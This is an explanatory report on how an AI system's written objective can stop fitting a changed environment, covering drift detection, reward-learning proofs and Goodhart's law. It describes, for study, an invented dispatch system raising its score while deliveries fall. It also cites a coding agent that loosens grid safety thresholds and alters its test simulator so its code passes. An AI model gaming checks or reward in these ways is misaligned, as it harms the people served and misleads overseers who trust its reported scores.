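# When an AI system's objective stops fitting a changed environment, and how this can be detected

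## What it means for an objective to stay the same while its environment changes

Many AI systems pursue an objective that somebody has written down, such as a score to raise, a reward to collect or an instruction to carry out. The people who write it have a particular environment in mind, meaning everything the system acts on, including the rules, the tools and the other people and machines in it. When the environment changes, the system can keep pursuing exactly the same objective and begin to do harm, even if its score does not fall. Work on this problem comes from reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with a numerical reward), statistics, economics, philosophy and AI safety.

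In an invented example, a parcel company uses an AI dispatch system to decide each night which courier carries which parcels, and in what order. The system earns one point for every parcel that a courier scans as delivered by the end of the day. Couriers scan parcels at the customer's door, so each point corresponds to a delivery. Then, to save time at the door, the company lets couriers scan parcels at the depot while they load the van. The score rises the next day, before the system has changed any routes, because parcels that come back undelivered now count. The system replans every night from the latest records, in which the fullest vans now earn the most points, so it starts giving couriers more parcels than they can deliver in a shift. Deliveries fall while the score keeps rising, even though the objective is still one point for every parcel scanned as delivered.

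### The basic terms

The written objective is the reward, score or instruction as literally stated, which here is one point per scan. The intent is what the people who wrote it wanted, which is for customers to get their parcels. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes goals as a hierarchy in which lower goals exist to serve higher ones. In its example, a delivery company's goal of timely delivery depends on each driver's goal of reaching the right stops. Being in control, on this account, includes being able to replace a lower goal once it no longer serves its purpose. The paper also counts social, economic and political conditions as part of the environment, and on that reading the environment includes a company rule about scanning as well as the roads.

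Most systems start with some gap between the written objective and what their developers intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of developers who train a language model to predict the next word, although they want a helpful and accurate product. The concern here is the narrower case of a written objective that matched the intent well enough at first but later stopped matching it.

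Reinforcement learning has a standard notation for this. At each step the environment is in some state s and the system takes an action a. A reward function R(s, a) gives a number to that step. The dynamics P(s′ | s, a) are the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to each next state s′. A policy, usually written π, is the rule that says which action the system takes in each state. Training looks for a policy with a high expected total reward:

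J(π, P) = expected value of R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + …

J depends on P as well as on R. In the parcel example, R is the same function before and after the new rule, but P changes. Loading a parcel used to lead to a scan only if the courier reached the door and found someone in, and now it leads to a scan almost every time. So the score of a fixed policy can change, and the ranking of two policies can reverse, even though R has not changed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares two evaluations of each policy, one by the stated human objective and one by the specified criterion, "under a fixed environment and horizon". That condition matters because both evaluations change in a new environment, and the policy that came top on both may now come top on only one.

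A label is the correct answer for one case, obtained from outside the system, such as a customer's confirmation that a parcel arrived. A reference point is anything that someone can check the system's behaviour against and that isn't computed from the current objective. Labels are reference points, and so are a person's judgement and a stored record of how many complaints arrive in a normal week. A monitor is a procedure that watches a running system and raises an alarm. Monitors often have to work without labels, because labels arrive late or never. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) mentions fraud that a bank confirms only after an investigation or a chargeback, and loan defaults that appear months after the lending decision. The usual substitute is a labelled reference batch from an earlier period, which helps only to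 the extent that the old cases still resemble the new ones.

### Three different failures

The depot rule produces an outdated objective, meaning that the written objective no longer matches the intent. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that a designer thinks of certain training scenarios and makes sure the reward leads to the right behaviour in them. The agent later meets other scenarios, such as a new type of terrain, where the same reward may lead to the wrong behaviour. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) gives the example of a self-driving car whose designers wrote its reward function for clear weather.

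A different failure occurs when the written objective is still right but the system learned another goal in training. Suppose the depot rule never came in, and a scan still means a delivery. The company trained the system in a district of small houses, where the plans that finished earliest also produced the most scans, and the system learned to finish early. When tower blocks with slow lifts go up, it finishes early by leaving them out. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the general case as one where the system is still capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, but its behaviour fits a different goal that agreed with the intended one during training. This definition relies on behaviour alone and doesn't assume that the system represents a goal internally. One of the paper's examples is an agent that keeps following its partner after the partner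 starts leading it to the wrong places.

In a broken strategy, the goal is also right, but an assumption about how to reach it is wrong. The dispatch system's goal is door scans, and its routes depend on a bridge being open to vans. When the city closes the bridge to vans, the couriers lose an hour each. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) build tests for this failure out of computer tasks, each consisting of an instruction, an environment and an automatic grader. They take a successful attempt, find an unstated assumption it relied on, and change the environment so that the assumption no longer holds. For example, if a program saved its results to a writable folder, they might make that folder read-only. The instruction and grader stay the same, and the task remains solvable.

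Some invented figures for a day with 1,000 parcels show why the distinction matters to anyone watching the score.

| Situation | Scanned as delivered | Actually arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 950 | 945 |
| Outdated objective (depot scanning) | 990 | 800 |
| Wrong learned goal (towers left out) | 780 | 776 |
| Broken strategy (bridge closed) | 820 | 816 |

When a system has learned the wrong goal or its strategy has stopped working, its written score drops, and a manager who checks the score will see a problem. This assumes that someone still computes the score once the system is in use, which is common for recommendation or ride-matching services but far from universal. When the objective is outdated, the score improves, so a manager who checks it will think the system is working well.

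Systems with the three failures also respond differently when told about a change. Singh and colleagues include a version of each task in which the instruction states the change but gives no advice, to separate the difficulty of noticing a change from the difficulty of adapting to it. The same method works for the parcels. A system with a broken strategy can route around the bridge once told about it. A system that has learned to finish early will use the news about slow lifts to avoid the towers more efficiently. A system with an outdated objective will fill the vans sooner when told about depot scanning. Real cases are less clear, since investigators have to judge from behaviour whether "finish early" was a goal or only a means, and two failures can occur together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore recommends tracing a failure to specification, learning, execution or their interaction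 before blaming the objective.

Most experiments test wrong learned goals or broken strategies, because an experimenter needs a measure of success that stays valid after the change, and the written objective is the easiest one to use. To study an outdated objective, the experimenter has to build a second measure, one that captures the intended outcome, and withhold it from the system. The outdated objective is still the central case in this report. Results about the other two cases bear on it only indirectly, because they show how systems behave in a changed environment when the written objective would still have exposed the error.

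### What can change

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026), a survey of systems that adapt from recent experience without retraining, sorts changes into eight categories. Five kinds of change cover most of the evidence on outdated objectives and related problems.

The simplest kind of change is a change in the dynamics, where the same action has different results. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a set of simulated environments that change over time, uses a frozen lake on which an agent moves in its chosen direction with probability θ₁. When the lake becomes more slippery, the probability changes to θ₂. The closed bridge is the same kind of change for the dispatch system, because the same route now takes longer.

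Permitted actions can change too. Singh and colleagues distinguish what an agent is able to do from what the rules allow it to do, and either can change without the other. For example, a city may ban vans from a street they can still physically drive down. The change can also be a new permission, like the depot rule, rather than a new prohibition.

A change in what a measurement means affects a written objective most directly, because the reward function takes measurements as its input. For example, a scan that used to record an arrival now records a loading, under the same name in the same column. This is easy to confuse with a change in the mix of cases, where records keep their meaning but some kinds of case become more common, as when more parcels go to tower blocks. Both are forms of drift, a broad term for any change after training in the inputs a system receives or in how those inputs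 relate to the right answer.

Leest and colleagues measured the error that results from confusing a change in the environment with a change in how it is recorded. Their model predicts which subscribers to a music service will cancel, partly from how much each one listens. Recorded listening can fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to cancel. It can also fall because a fault in joining two data tables fills in zeros for people who listen as much as before. The researchers simulated both situations and tried to estimate the model's current F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) without new labels. One method reweights old labelled cases to match the new mix of subscribers. Its average error was 0.01 when the mix had changed, but 0.16 when the table join had failed, which was worse than the 0.09 from assuming no change at all. A second method, which assumes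 that the subscribers are the same and only the recording has changed, had an error of 0.05 for the failed join and 0.41 for the changed mix. Because the researchers simulated the changes themselves, they knew the true score each time and could measure these errors reliably, but they did not measure how often companies make this mistake.

The last kind is a change in the behaviour of other actors. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when teammates or opponents alter their policies, the dynamics an agent faces change even if the surroundings do not. The algebra is short. If another actor chooses action b in state s with probability μ(b | s), the dynamics that the system experiences are

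P_eff(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b μ(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b).

When μ changes, P_eff changes, even though P stays the same. In the parcel company example, μ represents the couriers' habits. If every courier had kept scanning at the door out of pride, the depot rule would have had no effect.

One event can therefore involve several of these changes. The rule changed what couriers may do, which changed what they do and therefore what a scan means. The system can also cause a change itself. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, list this among four sources of change after deployment and give the example of a recommendation service whose suggestions alter its users' tastes. Similarly, overloaded routes could teach couriers to scan everything at the depot. *The Specification Trap* (2025) goes further and holds that a system's own operation makes any fixed statement of human values obsolete unless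 it is regularly updated. Behdin and colleagues also list evolving goals, where people come to want something new, but that is a different problem from the parcel example, in which the company still wants what it wanted before.

### Has something changed, and is the change harmful?

Detection involves finding out whether new data differs from old and, as a separate question, whether the difference is harmful. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) treated these as separate tasks in *Failing Loudly*. They found that statistical tests comparing the two samples worked best for detecting a difference. To judge whether the difference was harmful, it helped to train a classifier to tell old data from new and see what it picked out.

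Even in principle, it can be hard to tell whether an environment has changed. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) describes changes that leave everything observed under the current policy exactly as before. If the city closes a bridge that no van uses, the dispatch records don't show it, and only sending a van there on purpose would reveal the closure. Often, though, the evidence is available and the system doesn't use it. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), a test of language-model agents in changing environments, agents gave identical assessments before and after a real change in 36.3% of the eligible episodes, and one model, GPT-6-Luna, did so in 65.6%. Keplinger and colleagues also distinguish between being notified that the ice has become more slippery and knowing the new value θ₂, and an agent that has only the notice may still not know how to walk on the ice.

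A detected change may do no harm. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) compared monitors on 14 datasets, using models that make predictions from tables of data. They set each monitor to raise false alarms on about 5% of unchanged batches. On one dataset about people's incomes, the shift raised the model's accuracy by 9.4 percentage points, yet 12 of the 15 existing monitors raised the alarm every time. The researchers' own monitor raised no alarm there, but it gave almost constant false alarms on a bank-marketing dataset where accuracy had fallen by only 4.4 points, less than their threshold for harm.

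Let M be the set of inputs that the model gets wrong. If the right answer for each input stays the same, the error rate is the share of cases that fall in M, and a shift from an old distribution P₀ to a new one P₁ changes the error rate by P₁(M) − P₀(M). A large shift among inputs outside M therefore adds no errors, while a small shift into M adds errors but may barely change the overall statistics. Without labels, a monitor cannot determine which inputs are in M.

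Whether a change does harm also depends on the strategy in use. A closed bridge ruins the plans of a company that uses vans but doesn't affect one that uses bicycles. Because an arbitrary change may not affect the strategy, Singh and colleagues start from a successful attempt and look for what it relied on.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) calls a shift harmful if the model's expected loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse, rises too far above its level under conditions in which the model was known to perform well. Given labels, this standard works for wrong learned goals and broken strategies. But it gives the wrong answer for the depot rule if the loss comes from the written objective. The share of parcels without a scan falls from 5% to 1%, so by this standard the change counts as an improvement. Meanwhile,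 the share of parcels that never arrive rises from 5.5% to 20%, which somebody can learn only by asking the customers.

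## Proofs that a reward correct in one environment can be wrong in another

Writing a good reward function by hand is hard, so developers often have a program learn one from data. In inverse reinforcement learning, for example, the program observes an expert's choices and looks for a reward function that would explain them. Developers can then give the learned reward to another system as its written objective. Researchers have proved that a learned reward can be faultless in the environment where it was learned and badly wrong in a new one, and that for many kinds of data, collecting more of it in the old environment doesn't help.

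### Which rewards the data cannot tell apart

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) start from a true reward function R*, which represents what people want. The learning program receives only data that depend on R*, such as an expert's choices, which they write as f(R*). With unlimited data, a sensible program ends up with a reward R′ for which f(R′) = f(R*). Usually many rewards meet that condition, and more data from the same source cannot narrow them down.

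This ambiguity matters only if it affects what people do with the reward. Let g(R) be whatever someone wants to compute from it, such as the best policy in a particular environment. Learning R′ instead of R* does no harm as long as g(R′) = g(R*). So a data source is good enough for an application if, for every pair of rewards,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Doubling every reward doesn't change the best policy, so someone who only wants the best policy doesn't need to know the scale. Skalse and colleagues identify, for each common data source, exactly which changes to a reward can't be detected from the data. Two kinds of change are important here, and in both, the reward R(s, a, s′) can depend on the next state s′ as well as on the current state and the action.

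Potential shaping moves reward between earlier and later steps. It assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and sets

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. The agent receives an extra γ·Φ(s′) for entering state s′ and loses Φ(s′) when it leaves. The loss comes one step later, so discounting shrinks it to γ·Φ(s′) and the two amounts cancel. The change in total reward depends only on the starting state, so it is the same for every policy and the ranking of policies stays the same.

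S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of a single action. R₂ is an S′-redistribution of R₁ if the two have the same average for every state and action:

Σ P(s′ | s, a) · R₁(s, a, s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · R₂(s, a, s′), summing over s′.

An expert who maximises expected reward considers only these averages, so the expert behaves identically under R₁ and R₂. The same is true of an expert who makes mistakes, but makes them less often when they would lose more reward. More generally, S′-redistribution does not change the Q-function (the expected total reward after each action in each state) or anything computed from it.

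Unlike the formula for potential shaping, the formula for S′-redistribution contains the dynamics P. Two rewards with the same averages under the old dynamics may therefore have different averages under new ones.

### Two routes

Suppose a courier can take a fast route or a slow one. The fast route ends either in x, where the parcel arrives early, or in y, where it arrives broken, with probability 0.5 each. The true reward is 10 for x and −6 for y, which averages 2. The slow route always has a reward of 1, so an expert courier takes the fast one. A program that learns from this courier learns a reward of 2 for the fast route, whether it ends in x or y. This learned reward is an S′-redistribution of the true reward, with the same average, and it leads to the right choices under these conditions.

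Then roadworks make the fast route much rougher, and y now occurs 90% of the time.

| | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| Fast route before the roadworks | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2 | 2 |
| Fast route after the roadworks | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−6) = −4.4 | 2 |
| Slow route | 1 | 1 |

The system still takes the fast route, and each trip is now worth 5.4 less than a trip on the slow route. Knowing the new probabilities exactly would not help it, because its expected score on the fast route is still 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 2. Its score stays at 2 per trip, so a manager who watches the score will see nothing wrong, as with the depot rule. Much milder roadworks would also have made the slow route the better choice, since that happens once y occurs more than 56.25% of the time.

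Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues generalises this example. For any reward R₁, old dynamics P_old, new dynamics P_new and function L(s, a), there is a reward R₂ that is an S′-redistribution of R₁ under P_old and whose average under P_new equals L(s, a) for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed.

Because L can be anything, the learned value of the fast route after the roadworks could be anything too. To make it 50, for instance, the rewards for x and y need to satisfy

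0.5x + 0.5y = 2 and 0.1x + 0.9y = 50,

which gives −58 for x and 62 for y. The proof solves a pair of equations like this for each affected state and action. A solution always exists because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. All of these rewards fit the expert's behaviour before the roadworks equally well, so that behaviour gives the program no reason to prefer the true one.

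The theorem is about which rewards fit the data, not which of them a program will select. That depends on the program's inductive bias, its built-in tendency toward some solutions over others. A bias toward simple rewards might well lead a program to 2 and 2, but in another problem it might lead to the true reward. So the theorem rules out a guarantee that learned rewards won't fail, but it doesn't estimate how often they fail in practice. A program can also keep many candidate rewards instead of selecting one, as inverse reward design does.

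### New discount rates, new starting points and small changes

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a learned reward could have the same best policies as the true one in every possible environment. For the standard models of expert behaviour, they prove that nobody can guarantee this for arbitrary new dynamics or discount rates. The guarantee is trivial for new starting states, because if two rewards favour the same actions in every state, it doesn't matter where the agent begins. A parcel company could therefore open a second depot without making its learned reward wrong, provided that the original data covered the streets around the new depot and driving conditions stay the same.

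Potential shaping cancels out only at the original discount rate, so changing the rate can make a learned reward wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with an agent that can travel to its destination directly or by way of a stopover. Suppose the learned reward adds 90 for reaching the stopover and subtracts 100 for the step after it. At a discount rate of 0.9 these cancel, since 0.9 × 100 = 90. At 0.95 the detour loses 5 in value, and at 0.8 it gains 10, which may be enough to change the agent's route. Larger additions and subtractions would distort the choice more.

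Skalse and Abate's second paper proves that a small change in the environment can cause a large error. Their first paper had presumed that similar dynamics would lead to similar policies, and left the question for later work. The second paper uses a scale from 0 to 1 to measure how differently two rewards rank policies. If the dynamics differ at all, even in a single state, then at least two rewards that fit the old data are at the maximum distance of 1 from each other in the new environment.

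The two routes show how this can happen. Suppose y becomes slightly more common, rising from 50% to 51%. The true value of the fast route falls from 2 to 1.84, so it is still the better choice. But if the program had learned a reward of 102 for x and −98 for y, the fast route's average learned reward would fall from 2 to 0, and the system would wrongly switch to the slow route.

A change this small can cause an error this large only if the learned rewards are extreme. If the program can only choose rewards between −10 and 10, the learned value after this change is at most 0.32 away from the true value, and the system still takes the fast route. Limiting the size of rewards therefore gives some protection against small changes in this example, but none in the 90% case, where the learned rewards were both 2 and so already within that range.

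A change that makes the environment more predictable can also expose an error in the reward. In Skalse and Abate's grid example, an agent on a slippery floor tries to move right and is equally likely to land on the square to its right, the square above that one, or the square below it. Two reward functions both give an average reward of 1 for trying to move right. When the floor stops being slippery, one rewards the agent for going right and the other rewards it for going left.

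### When a learned reward does carry over

Theorem 4.2 applies only if rewards can depend on the next state. If a reward depends only on the current state and action, it is the same for every outcome, so it can't be redistributed among outcomes. Researchers often restrict rewards this way for convenience, but the restriction helps only if what people want, as well as what the program learns, doesn't depend on the outcome. The faulty reward in the roadworks example has this restricted form, since it gives 2 for the fast route regardless of the outcome. A program that assumed outcomes didn't matter would have been certain to make that mistake.

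Even when the assumption is true, one expert in one environment leaves a good deal open. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate an earlier result that the program can still choose one number freely for each state. This happens because potential shaping survives in an averaged form:

R₂(s, a) = R₁(s, a) + γ · Σ P_old(s′ | s, a) · Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

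The reward now depends on the old environment's dynamics. The added terms still cancel in that environment, but they may not cancel when the dynamics change.

#### Learning from several environments

Watching experts in more than one environment can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the program had data from couriers both before and after the roadworks, and that the data revealed the average value of the fast route each time. It would then have two equations,

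0.5x + 0.5y = 2 and 0.1x + 0.9y = −4.4,

and their only solution is the true reward, 10 for x and −6 for y. If the route had five possible outcomes, the program would need five sufficiently different sets of probabilities.

Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition for rewards that depend on the state and action. They assume two experts who share the same reward and who maximise it together with a bonus for varying their actions. They also assume that the program knows the dynamics of both environments. For each expert, the program has to work out one unknown value per state, which makes 2|S| unknowns if there are |S| states. The requirement that both experts have the same reward supplies the equations. Let T¹ₐ and T²ₐ be the matrices of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments, I the identity matrix, and γ₁ and γ₂ the discount rates. Stacking the rows

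( I − γ₁T¹ₐ | I − γ₂T²ₐ )

for all the actions gives one large matrix. The program can recover the reward, up to an added constant, if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. In other words, the equations have to determine everything except the constant, which no expert's behaviour could reveal and which doesn't affect the best policy.

This condition is easy to check when the dynamics are known exactly. When they are estimated, small errors can change a matrix's rank and make the check unreliable, so Rolland and colleagues derive a separate condition for that case. They also show that a reward the program has not fully identified can sometimes still produce the best policy in a third environment.

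Rolland and colleagues prove that, in any environment with a variable the agent cannot affect, some ambiguity about the reward remains however many experts the program watches. Such variables include the weather and, in some models, customer demand. For example, if the true reward includes a bonus for days of high demand, every policy gains the same amount from it, so the program cannot infer the bonus from any expert's behaviour. This ambiguity does no harm until the environment changes so that the system can raise demand itself.

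This is difficult in practice because somebody has to observe experts in suitable environments before the change. The parcel company could not have watched couriers work under a scanning rule that nobody had thought of yet. It could collect new demonstrations after the rule took effect, but only if it already knew it needed them.

#### Learning from comparisons

Developers can also learn a reward by asking people which of two behaviours they prefer, as they commonly do when training language models. These comparisons can contain more information than an expert's actions. A person who compares an early delivery with a broken parcel shows that the two are worth different amounts, whereas the courier's choice of route shows only their average value.

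Skalse and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, people's comparisons of short stretches of behaviour determine the reward of every transition possible in the environment. The proof requires unlimited data and assumes that people's mistakes follow a particular formula, becoming less likely as the difference in value between the options grows. If people never made mistakes, their answers would show only which option was better, not by how much, and that isn't always enough to find the best policy when outcomes are random.

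Comparisons also put no constraint on the reward of impossible transitions, which matters when a change makes one of them possible. Couriers never scanned at the depot before the new rule, so if the parcel company had learned its reward from comparisons, none of them would have included a scan there. The learned reward for such a scan could have been any number.

#### Separating the reward from the dynamics

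Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover from a single expert a reward that will transfer to other environments. It trains a policy to imitate the expert while training a classifier to distinguish the policy's behavior from the expert's. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) explain in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the classifier contains a reward term and a separate shaping term of the form γ·h(s′) − h(s). The shaping term is meant to absorb whatever depends on the dynamics of the training environment, leaving a reward term that works elsewhere.

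The method requires a true reward that depends only on the state. Zhang and colleagues add a condition on the environment, for discount rates close to 1:

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1,

where P contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the best policy. This holds exactly when that policy has only one group of states that it can enter and never leave. Developers often don't know P, so Zhang and colleagues ask how likely the condition is if P is random, with no set of transition probabilities favoured over any other. They find that it holds with high probability when the number of states is large.

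Several teams have reported that rewards learned in this way transferred poorly. Some blamed the assumption that the reward and shaping terms can be cleanly separated, while Zhang and colleagues blamed unstable training and recommended using different training algorithms in the old and new environments. The two routes suggest a more fundamental problem when outcomes are random. Suppose that x and y are places the courier passes through before returning to the start, with a reward of 10 at x and −6 at y. The reward now depends only on the state, and the rank condition holds. But a reward of 2 at each place would still produce the same behaviour before the roadworks and the wrong behaviour afterwards. The rank condition alone therefore does not ensure that a reward transfers.

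### An objective fixed before anyone knows the environment

The results so far concern rewards that a program learns in one known environment. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a designer who must set an objective without knowing the environment at all. The designer values outcomes according to a true reward r*, but can only write down an approximation r̂. A highly capable agent then learns exactly how the environment works and chooses the policy that maximises r̂. Both rewards are consequentialist, meaning that they depend on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about.

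Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. V₀ is the best expected result, judged by r*, from a policy that contains no information about either the environment or the designer's wishes. Their example is an untrained robot that falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but does little damage. V̄ is the best expected result when a highly capable agent maximises a reward unrelated to the designer's wishes, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of that result. The paper considers situations where V̄ is much lower than V₀, because an agent that skilfully rearranges the world for an arbitrary purpose is more dangerous than one that does nothing. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀.

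Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information that r̂ must contain about r* for the agent's expected performance to reach the threshold:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

The left-hand side is the number of bits of information. On the right, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probabilities, and it grows as V̄ + σ̄/2 approaches zero. Each outcome has an average probability, over the possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these averages.

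Roughly, D is the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. The designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable, so the objective has to work like a list of contingency plans, with a second safe outcome in case the first is unattainable, and so on. The list needs about 1/p entries.

Marklund and colleagues apply this to a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. So the agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that its code still passes, which creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could fix this loophole after discovering it, but there are too many loopholes to list in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take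 terabytes, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

Those figures are much less certain than the theorem. Suppose that V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01 and p is one in a million. D is then about 2.3 bits, and the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes. A single safe outcome would require terabytes only if about one in 2^(8 trillion) outcomes were safe. Nobody has measured how rare safe outcomes are in a real environment, so the theorem doesn't establish that a safe objective is impractical to write.

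The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad would reveal nothing about a blackout that lasts a minute longer. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups that share the same reward, and p now refers to the most attainable group. Marklund and colleagues argue that the grouping makes little difference, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. But if a group is so broad that the agent can nearly always reach some outcome in it, p is close to 1 and the long list of contingencies is no longer needed. A group such as "the grid keeps running within its safety limits" might be that broad.

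A third theorem shows that, for agents with limited capabilities, however little information the designer can supply, some objective leads to a better result than V₀ as long as the agent's policy stays close enough to an uninformed one. The theorem assumes only that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original version during reinforcement learning, although this limits how useful the model can become.

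In this model the environment is unknown at first but never changes. The model still resembles the situation after a change of rules, because the people who wrote the old objective did not know what the new rules would be. The main difference is that those people can revise the objective. Marklund and colleagues expect that an agent would do better if the designer could correct the objective while watching the agent work, or if the agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of, but they leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe. They also leave open whether the theorem applies to systems that stop learning before release, since such systems may not be maximising any objective.

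## Arguments from economics and philosophy about changed rules

Economists encountered a version of this problem in the 1970s, when governments tried to steer their economies using statistical relationships that had been reliable until then. In the proofs about learned rewards, the dynamics simply change. Economists explained why changing the rules changes the dynamics when the environment contains people. Philosophers add that the terms in an objective can also stop meaning what they meant when someone wrote them.

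Central banks in the early 1970s wanted to control inflation but couldn't set it directly, so many adopted a target for the money supply, which can be measured in several ways. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Charles Goodhart, who spent many years as an economist at the Bank of England, recalls that each country tended to choose the measure with the most stable past relationship to incomes and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a statistical relationship tends to break down once somebody tries to use it for control. Strathern later gave the remark its best-known form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

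The events of the 1970s fit Goodhart's law but don't establish it. Goodhart meant the law as a throwaway line and says that it rested on limited observation. Much else was changing at the time, including oil prices and inflation. Britain had also reformed its monetary policy in 1971, with results that Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, describes as troublesome. In addition, if a government picks the measure that has looked most stable, some of that stability was probably luck, and the relationship is likely to weaken more than the others even if nobody uses it as a target.

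### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, supplied the reasoning that Goodhart's remark lacked. The target of his criticism was a standard kind of economic model:

y_next = F(y, x, θ, ε).

Here y is the present state of the economy, x is what the government controls (such as tax rates), and ε is a random shock. F is an equation whose form economists choose, and θ is the numbers they estimate from past data. The argument has five steps.

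1. To compare policies, economists put different values of x into the model and leave F and θ as they were.
2. F and θ summarise the decisions of households and firms, who do what is best for them in their circumstances.
3. What is best for them depends on what they expect to happen, such as whether a tax cut will last.
4. When the government adopts a new policy, people who understand it change their expectations, and therefore their decisions.
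5. So θ changes with the policy, and a comparison that holds θ fixed gives the wrong answer.

Lucas argues that a good record of short-term forecasts does not show that a model can predict the effects of a new policy, because forecasters can follow slow changes by repeatedly adjusting their estimates of the model's parameters, θ, to recent data.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The standard estimates of its effect assumed that firms would regard the credit as permanent. But governments use such credits to get firms to invest during a slump, which works best if firms expect the credit to end. Suppose a machine costs 100 and the credit is 10%. Lucas assumes that capital costs 14% a year and that machines lose 15% of their value each year. Without a credit, a year's use of the machine costs 114 − 85 = 29. A permanent credit reduces the purchase price to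 90, but it also reduces the resale value by 10%, because buyers of used machines could get new ones at a discount. A year's use then costs 102.6 − 76.5 = 26.1.

If the credit lasts only a year, the firm still pays 90, but it owns a machine worth the full 85 afterwards. The table assumes that such a credit returns after five years on average. In years without it, firms allow for a one-in-five chance that it will return, which would lower the value of their machines.

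| What firms expect | Yearly cost, credit off | Yearly cost, credit on | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permanent credit | 29 | 26.1 | 2.9 |
| A credit that comes and goes | 30.7 | 17.6 | 13.1 |

In Lucas's model, the extra equipment that firms want is proportional to the fall in cost, so the temporary credit has about 4.5 times the effect of the permanent one. Lucas thought the true ratio would be somewhat lower, because firms take more than a year to adjust. The 4.5 figure comes from his model rather than from economic data, so it shows only how large the error could be.

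His argument also applies to the Phillips curve, the historical tendency for unemployment to be lower when inflation is higher. In Lucas's model, sellers produce more when prices are higher than they expected, because they partly mistake a general rise in prices for a rise in the price of their own product. If inflation varies around 2%, output is higher in years when inflation reaches 4%, and an economist finds a stable relationship between the two. But if the government keeps inflation at 4%, sellers come to expect 4% and the extra output disappears.

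The same reasoning applies to an AI system that works among people. The dynamics of the dispatch system's environment depend on μ, the couriers' habits, and Lucas's argument implies that μ depends partly on the company's rules. If the company starts paying couriers for each scan, no amount of old records will show how they will scan from then on.

Lucas thought economists could predict the effects of some new policies by estimating θ as a function of the policy rule, provided the government announces a stable rule and people understand it. This is much harder with a policy nobody has seen before, and Lucas doubted that anyone could work out what firms had expected when the United States introduced its tax credit in 1962. Economists Marcellino and Salmon note that some of their colleagues accept the critique almost without question while many others ignore it. How much the critique matters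 in a particular case depends on how strongly people respond to the new policy, which logic alone cannot establish.

### Changes that the optimiser causes

Goodhart's law now covers several mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four, two of which are especially relevant to changed environments. In the paper, G is the true goal and M is the measure that stands in for it.

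In the extremal mechanism, the optimiser, meaning whoever or whatever is trying to raise M, reaches conditions in which the old relationship between M and G no longer holds. One reason may be that the measure was a simplification that worked only in the ordinary range. Another is what Manheim and Garrabrant call a change in regime, for which they give a simple model:

G = M + x if M ≤ a, and G = M + y if M > a.

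Someone who has only seen cases below a can learn the relationship there perfectly and still be wrong about cases above a. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for, so the usual relationship between measured wind speed and damage no longer holds. The boundary at a was always there and the optimiser crossed it, so nothing in this model changes over time, despite its name.

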